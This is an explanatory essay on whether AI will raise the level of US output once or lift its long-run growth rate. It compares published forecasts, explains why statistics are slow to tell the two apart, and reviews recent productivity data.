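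AI affects research in this model mainly by making the economy richer. Research receives a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI, so when AI raises GDP by 32%, research input also rises by 32%. With λ/(1−φ) at 0.35, almost the same as in the earlier examples, the extra input would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%. That takes decades, however, and the stock is only 0.6% higher by 2030.

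Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, partly because in their model new ideas never lead to more automation. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside reviewer also thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. However, the model's assumptions already include some of that speed-up, because it takes gains in AI capability as given, and in the extreme scenario those gains would probably require AI that improves itself.

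We can infer little about growth after 2030 from the 15.4% figure, because that figure depends on AI becoming able to do more tasks, people using it more often, and each use saving more. If all three stopped improving in 2030, growth would fall back to about 2.4%, plus a temporary boost as unemployed workers found jobs.

Now suppose instead that all three continue along the curves in the paper and that displaced workers all find new jobs. Leaving aside the extra research, the paper's equations then put GDP at about 2.8 times its no-AI path in 2035 and 3.4 times in 2040. Growth would average only about 6% a year between those two dates. GDP could never rise above about 5.7 times the no-AI path, even if AI did cognitive work for free, because the model has no robots and people would still do the other 38% of today's work. Even the extreme scenario is thus a level effect, though an enormous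 one. (The lack of robots is also the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.)

### Forecasts that look further ahead

In 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise both the level of GDP and, very slightly, its long-run growth rate. It estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, almost 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to yearly growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then fades to a permanent boost of less than 0.04 points, which would take at least 25 years to add 1% to GDP.

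That small permanent effect comes from a shift toward the industries that AI affects most, where productivity was already growing faster than average. This shift is the least secure part of the projection, because such industries tend to shrink as a share of the economy when weak links limit output.

Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* also states its results as levels. The consultancy expects AI to raise US productivity by about 3.5% over the next decade. In its most optimistic case, GDP in the G7 countries is 8% higher by 2060, which averages less than a quarter of a percentage point a year.

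*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) is a large survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group predicted GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically project 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

The survey also asked about a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that, in this scenario, respondents predicted GDP growth of 3.5% a year for 2050, even though a much smaller share of people would be working or looking for work. Faster growth two decades after the breakthrough is closer to a growth-rate effect than anything in the ten-year forecasts, but it could still be part of a long transition to a higher level of output. Differences between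 the scenarios for AI's capabilities explained only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts. Most of the disagreement was about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

Some models produce much faster growth. In simulations by the research organisation RAND, embracing AI agents makes growth 3.8 percentage points faster between 2025 and 2045. If growth were that much faster every year, the economy would be about twice as large by 2045 as it would otherwise have been.

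| Forecast | Estimate | Period | What kind of effect it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP 0.66% higher | Ten years | Level |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP 6.8% higher | Ten years | Level |
| OECD (2024) | TFP growth 0.25–0.6 points higher | Ten years | Level |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Productivity growth 1.5 points higher | Ten years | Could be either |
| Oxford Economics, central case | US productivity 3.5% higher | Ten years | Could be either |
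| Penn Wharton | GDP 1.5% higher, then 3.7% | To 2035 and 2075 | Level, plus under 0.04 points a year for good |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | GDP 1.6% higher, growing 2.4% | To 2030 | Level, without robots |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | GDP 8.3% higher, growing 5.4% | To 2030 | Level, without robots |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | GDP 32% higher, growing 15.4% | To 2030 | Level, without robots |
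| Survey, if AI advances very fast | GDP growth of 3.5% | In 2050 | Could be either |
| RAND | Growth 3.8 points higher | 2025–2045 | Could be either |
| Moll and Imas | GDP growth of 4–5% | Next 10–15 years | Could be either |
| Dario Amodei | GDP growth of 10–15% | Unspecified | Could be either |

### Could growth soon reach 10% or more?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Moll and Imas consider this extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI's abilities to keep advancing very quickly, but think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline for growth, with enormous uncertainty.

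They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people a hundred times as rich. By the same arithmetic, Amodei's range would make the economy between 4 and 8 times as large in 15 years.

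Even double-digit growth can be a level effect if it is temporary. Compared with 2% growth, a decade at 10% leaves output 2.1 times as high, and a decade at 15% leaves it 3.3 times as high. Some of the weak-links models allow gains of that size, after which growth would slow again. Moll and Imas leave open what the economy will look like in 2080 or 2100, so their dispute with Amodei is about how quickly the gains arrive.

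Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows such growth, but they argue that five assumptions would all have to hold:

1. *Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.* Adoption is still far from that. Korinek and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Economists in the forecasting survey also pointed out, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build.
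2. *People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.* History is mostly against this. Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, notes that the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second, yet electricity generation is now only about 2% of UK GDP.
3. *Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.* If automation takes away wages, it also takes away customers. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, found no discussion of such a collapse in demand in the papers behind the published forecasts, all of which predict that AI will raise growth.
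4. *AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.*
5. *AI automates research, and technology then grows explosively.*

The extreme scenario suggests that Moll and Imas's assumptions are stricter than they need to be. It reaches 15% growth with hardly any contribution from new ideas, so the fifth assumption isn't strictly necessary, although self-improving AI may be needed to reach the capabilities the scenario assumes. It also doesn't require automating the whole economy, since AI does less than a third of all tasks.

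A second argument for fast growth is that AI can add workers as well as better tools. Coey suggests treating AI as digital labour, which grows with investment and could relieve the shortage of people. A technical note by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving uses the growth formula of the fully automated A·K economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes two dollars of machines and 5% of them wear out each year, 15% growth requires investing 40% of output. If digital workers are so cheap that one dollar of machines is enough, the same growth requires investing only 20%, about the usual share. But this growth is possible only once machines do nearly everything, and only if land, energy and materials don't run short.

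Investment is the biggest problem for the extreme scenario. Its capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. At the paper's ratio of capital to output, that extra capital is worth about 2.2 times US GDP in 2024. The economy would have to add nearly all of it between mid-2026 and 2030, using about half its output in those years, on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues allow for money from abroad and argue that data centres take only a year or two to build. Chips may also become cheap enough to do the same work with far less investment. Even so, the investment required makes a year of 15% growth by 2030 look very unlikely, which supports Moll and Imas on the timing. It is weaker evidence about the late 2030s, because there would be more time to build.

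With less capital, the gains would be smaller but still large. When Korinek and colleagues make the supply of capital a third as responsive to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% above its no-AI path in 2030 instead of 32%.

Moll has also made a bet on the question with the philosopher William MacAskill. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and only humans count toward the population. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and three others made similar bets at the same odds.

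At odds of 4 to 1, betting on such growth is worthwhile for anyone who thinks its chance is above 20%, so both sides could consider it unlikely. Growth of 12% a year would fall within Amodei's range and far exceed Moll and Imas's baseline, but Moll would still win the bet. A single year of 15% growth would settle it in MacAskill's favour, even if growth returned to 2% the year after.

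## Could economic statistics show which of the two is happening?

A year of 15% growth would be obvious in the official figures. A rise of one percentage point in the growth rate, which is closer to what most forecasters expect, could go unnoticed for a decade or more, and it would take much longer to tell whether the rise lasts.

### How long it takes to notice a rise in growth

Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, put the standard deviation of annual growth in US output per hour at 1.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The average over T years has a standard error of about 1.5/√T, so a one-point rise in growth takes nine years to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Even then, the chance of detecting the rise is only about 50%, because random variation is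 as likely to make it look smaller as larger. For an 80% chance, the rise has to equal 2.8 standard errors, which takes 18 years.

| Rise in yearly growth | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 100 | 196 |
| 0.5 points | 36 | 71 |
| 1 point | 9 | 18 |
| 2 points | 3 | 5 |
| 5 points | 1 | 1 |

These estimates of the wait are optimistic because they assume that economists know the old average exactly and that a temporary deviation in one year doesn't carry over to the next. In the model of Goto and colleagues, about 40% of such a deviation carries over, which could nearly double the wait.

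Of the two economies described at the start, one has a 10% level gain spread over ten years (case A) and the other has 3% growth for good (case B). In case A, the extra growth ends after ten years, so the chance that anyone ever detects it is only slightly better than even. From year 11, growth differs by one percentage point between the two cases, and economists need another 18 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In case B, they could then rule out a ten-year transition in about year 28, but ruling out a 30-year transition would take until about year 48. However long growth stays high, some longer transition would fit the data equally well.

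Revisions make the early years even harder to interpret. Goto and colleagues find that the typical revision to a year's growth in output per hour, from the first estimate to the latest, is about one percentage point, as large as the rise in question. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, the data available in 1996 showed productivity growth of 0.89% a year for 1989 to 1995. By 2000 the figure was 1.40%, and it is now 1.51%.

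Better data would solve only part of the problem. According to Goto and colleagues, later years of growth improve estimates of a past trend more than revisions do. Even after 12 more years of data, the margin of error around the trend in output per hour is still about half its initial width.

### What electricity and computers did to growth

US income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870, a period in which electric power, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived. Charles Jones writes in a 2026 essay, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2026), that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

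Computers raised growth for a while. In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, Fernald (2014) finds that US productivity growth sped up from about 1995, then slowed around 2004 to roughly its pace of 1973 to 1995. The slowdown began before the financial crisis and was especially strong in industries that produced information technology or used a lot of it. Construction, finance and natural resources, the industries most affected by the boom of the 2000s, can't explain the slowdown, because productivity slowed even more in the rest of the economy. Fernald describes the effect of information technology as essentially a "drawn-out level effect".

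Economists struggled to see this at the time. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. With data only up to 1997, two years after the speed-up began, the probability was rising but inconclusive. The end of the speed-up was also hard to date. Fernald's tests put the slowdown in late 2003 or early 2006, depending on whether output is measured by spending or by income.

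Each technology may have raised output once, on top of a 2% growth rate that had some other cause. Or the 2% may have consisted largely of such one-time gains, in which case growth would have fallen without them. Conversable Economist suggests the second explanation.

Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, reports that output per hour grew nearly 3% a year during the computer boom but only about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. The faster growth did not last, so computers had a level effect, but the boom also helped keep long-run average growth near 2%.

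Level effects can sustain growth if new ones keep arriving. According to Syverson, past general purpose technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, so each raised the level of output by roughly 10% to 35%. If a new technology raised output by 25% every 25 years, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to average yearly growth. On this reading, AI has to produce a gain of the usual size just to keep growth at 2%. Faster average growth would require a larger gain, or several gains in quicker succession.

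The 150-year growth record is good evidence against expecting every important technology to raise the growth rate above 2%. It is much weaker evidence that such technologies don't matter for long-run growth, because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that most US productivity growth would have disappeared without new automation after 1950, though their data on automation are weak.

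### How much past growth could not continue

Growth can also look steady during a long transition. In 2002, Charles Jones separated US growth from 1953 to 1993 into its sources. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) extended the calculation to 2007. Jones's 2022 version adds a rough estimate of the gains from putting workers and other resources to better use.

| Source of growth in income per person since the 1950s | Points a year |
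|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| A larger workforce, and therefore more researchers | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **2.0** |

Only the last source can continue forever, and only if the population keeps growing. The others account for more than 80% of growth, but each has a limit. Average schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade in the twentieth century, and each extra year raised productivity by 5% to 7%. Graduation rates have been roughly flat since the 1990s. The share of people in work rose from about 55% to 62% and can't exceed 100%. Removing barriers that kept women and Black Americans out of skilled jobs raised output, but it can't add further growth once the barriers are gone.

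The research figure is the least certain. Jones assumes that 1% more researchers eventually raise technology by a third of a percent, the same ratio as in the earlier examples. A workforce that grows 1% a year then contributes 0.33 points. New ideas contribute 1 point in total, so the other 0.67 must come from a rising share of people in research. If the ratio were one half, the temporary sources would account for 75% of growth. If φ were 1, more research could raise growth permanently, and the research share wouldn't belong among the temporary sources. The remaining temporary sources (education, employment and better use of resources) would still make up half of growth.

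Transitional growth can last for generations. At 2% a year, US income per person quadrupled in the 70 years after 1950. Growth of 0.33% a year, the part Jones considers sustainable, would have raised it by only about a quarter. The share of people working in research can also keep rising for a long time. If it grows 2% a year, as in Jones's calculation, a share that starts at 1% takes about 140 years to reach 16%.

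The effect of even a single boost to research can fade slowly if φ is close to 1. Jones calculates that if φ is 0.8, the value for computer chips, a boost that raises growth from 1% to 2% would take 203 years to lose half its effect.

A level effect is defined by comparing output with its old path. That baseline is hard to choose for AI because growth might not have stayed at 2% without it. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) calls the extra sources of past growth inherently temporary. If they run out over the next few decades while AI raises growth by just as much, measured growth will stay at 2%. Many people would then conclude that AI had done nothing, although it had caused a growth-rate effect.

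### What US productivity shows so far

US productivity is growing faster than before the pandemic. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. This is well above the 1.5% rate from 2007 to 2019 but barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. Growth in the latest quarter was 4.9% at an annual rate, revised up from a first estimate of 3.6%.

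Syverson dates the current faster trend from mid-2022, with growth of about 2.2% a year. Average growth measured over four years has a standard error of 0.75 percentage points, so a rise of at least 0.7 points would appear about one time in six even if the underlying rate had not changed. Starting the comparison where the data turn upward makes such a chance rise even more likely.

Most of the evidence suggests that AI has contributed little to the speed-up:

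- Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find only small effects on aggregate productivity so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They nevertheless expect large and persistent effects later.
- Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a few industries account for most of the gains. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but AI adoption explains little of the change in the total.
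- Syverson also finds a positive relationship between industries' AI use and their productivity gains, but can't rule out chance. The relationship more than doubles in strength without retail, where productivity accelerated despite little use of AI. Syverson admits that leaving out retail is statistically risky.

Some economists are more optimistic. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, wrote in March 2026 that a large upward revision to the aggregate data showed signs of gains from AI. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* puts trend growth at 2.5%, compared with less than 2% from 2009 to 2019. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that output per hour can also rise because firms cut excess hours after a disruption. Hours still rose in the past year, but by only 0.2%, while output rose 2.6%.

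Official statistics may also understate AI's early effect. Firms that adopt AI have to train workers and redesign how they operate. Syverson explains that statisticians count the cost of this work but mostly don't count the result as investment, even though it will help the firm for years. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. Later, when firms benefit from this uncounted investment, measured productivity growth is too high. Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

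For example, suppose firms gradually shift 2% of the economy's output into such work over four years. Measured growth is then about half a point a year too low. If they later phase that work out over another four years, measured growth is about half a point a year too high, which could look like an acceleration even if true growth was constant. Syverson's work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock suggests that the understatement can last well over a decade. Slow measured growth therefore doesn't prove that AI is having no effect, and a later surge could overstate its lasting contribution.

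### Why building data centres can raise growth without lasting effects

An investment boom raises GDP because building and equipping data centres is production. Suppose a country increases its spending on domestically built data centres from 1% to 2% of GDP in one year, using idle workers and machines. GDP growth is about one percentage point higher that year. If spending then stays at 2%, it adds nothing more to growth. If it falls back to 1%, growth is about one percentage point lower that year, and output returns to its old path.

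The spending alone therefore has neither a level effect nor a growth-rate effect. Using the finished data centres can have either effect, depending on what AI does with them, and the gain can continue after construction stops.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate the effect of investment in data centres and their equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, this investment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment was imported and GDP counts only domestic production. The effect is about 0.6% if it includes the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices.

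These estimates exclude productivity gains from AI by design. Furman thinks such gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs small and debatable. If investment stays at the 1.6% of GDP above trend expected by the end of the year, the boost to GDP levels off at about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If the boom and the stock-market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

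The boom is too recent and too small to explain the faster productivity growth of recent years. It began in mid-2024, two years after the speed-up, and an increase of 0.6% over that time is less than 0.3 percentage points a year. Some of the increase came from higher employment, which doesn't necessarily raise output per hour.

Total factor productivity (TFP) helps to separate better technology from additional equipment because it excludes what the extra equipment contributes. The San Francisco Fed's model gives a 57% probability that the economy is in a period of high growth when it uses labour productivity, but only 21% when it uses TFP. Much of the recent gain may therefore come from more capital. But labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP in the mid-1990s, shortly before the strongest years of the computer boom.

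### Which statistics could give an answer sooner

Productivity in industries that use a lot of AI could show that AI is affecting the economy before national totals do. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, recommend watching whether productivity grows faster in these industries than in the rest, though it might have done so even without AI. So far the gap has been fairly stable. If it widened, that would be consistent with either a one-time rise in the level of output or a lasting rise in its growth rate. Three other measures are more directly relevant to telling the two apart.

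**Research productivity.** In the earlier example of a one-time doubling of research, technology growth falls from 2% to 1.59% within ten years. If AI's help kept increasing fast enough, growth would stay at 2%. After a decade, progress per human researcher would therefore be about a fifth lower in the first case than in the second. Across the whole economy, normal fluctuations in productivity would hide that difference. It would be easier to see in fields such as chips or crops, where researchers can measure progress directly, but those fields may not represent the rest of the economy. Economists would also have to account for the long decline in research productivity already seen in most fields, and decide how to count AI's own work as research input.

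**The pace of automation.** Counting newly automated tasks would show whether automation was continuing or had been a single wave. But by Jones and Tonetti's estimates, raising annual growth by one percentage point would require automating only 2.4% of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1.7%. After ten years, people would do about 15% of all tasks instead of 16%, and current estimates are nowhere near accurate enough to detect that difference.

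More frequent data don't measure AI's effect on economic output. As Soto and colleagues point out, tests of how long a task AI can complete show what is technically possible, but not whether firms can use it profitably. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, but its headline figures don't show how much work AI does for them.

When tasks are weak links, meaning that the least productive ones limit output, capital's share of income rises as firms automate more tasks and falls as machines get better at tasks they already do. If AI kept improving while capital's share fell, firms would probably be running out of tasks to automate, and growth would be likely to slow. If capital's share rose steadily toward 100%, people would be becoming inessential to production, and growth could keep accelerating. A stable share is weak evidence either way, because very different futures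 look alike for about 75 years in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which are based on past patterns.

Labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The rest of income includes profits as well as the return on machines, so a low labour share doesn't by itself show that machines are replacing people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% in a year. Strong demand or higher prices could have caused such a rapid rise, and either could reverse without any change in what machines can do.
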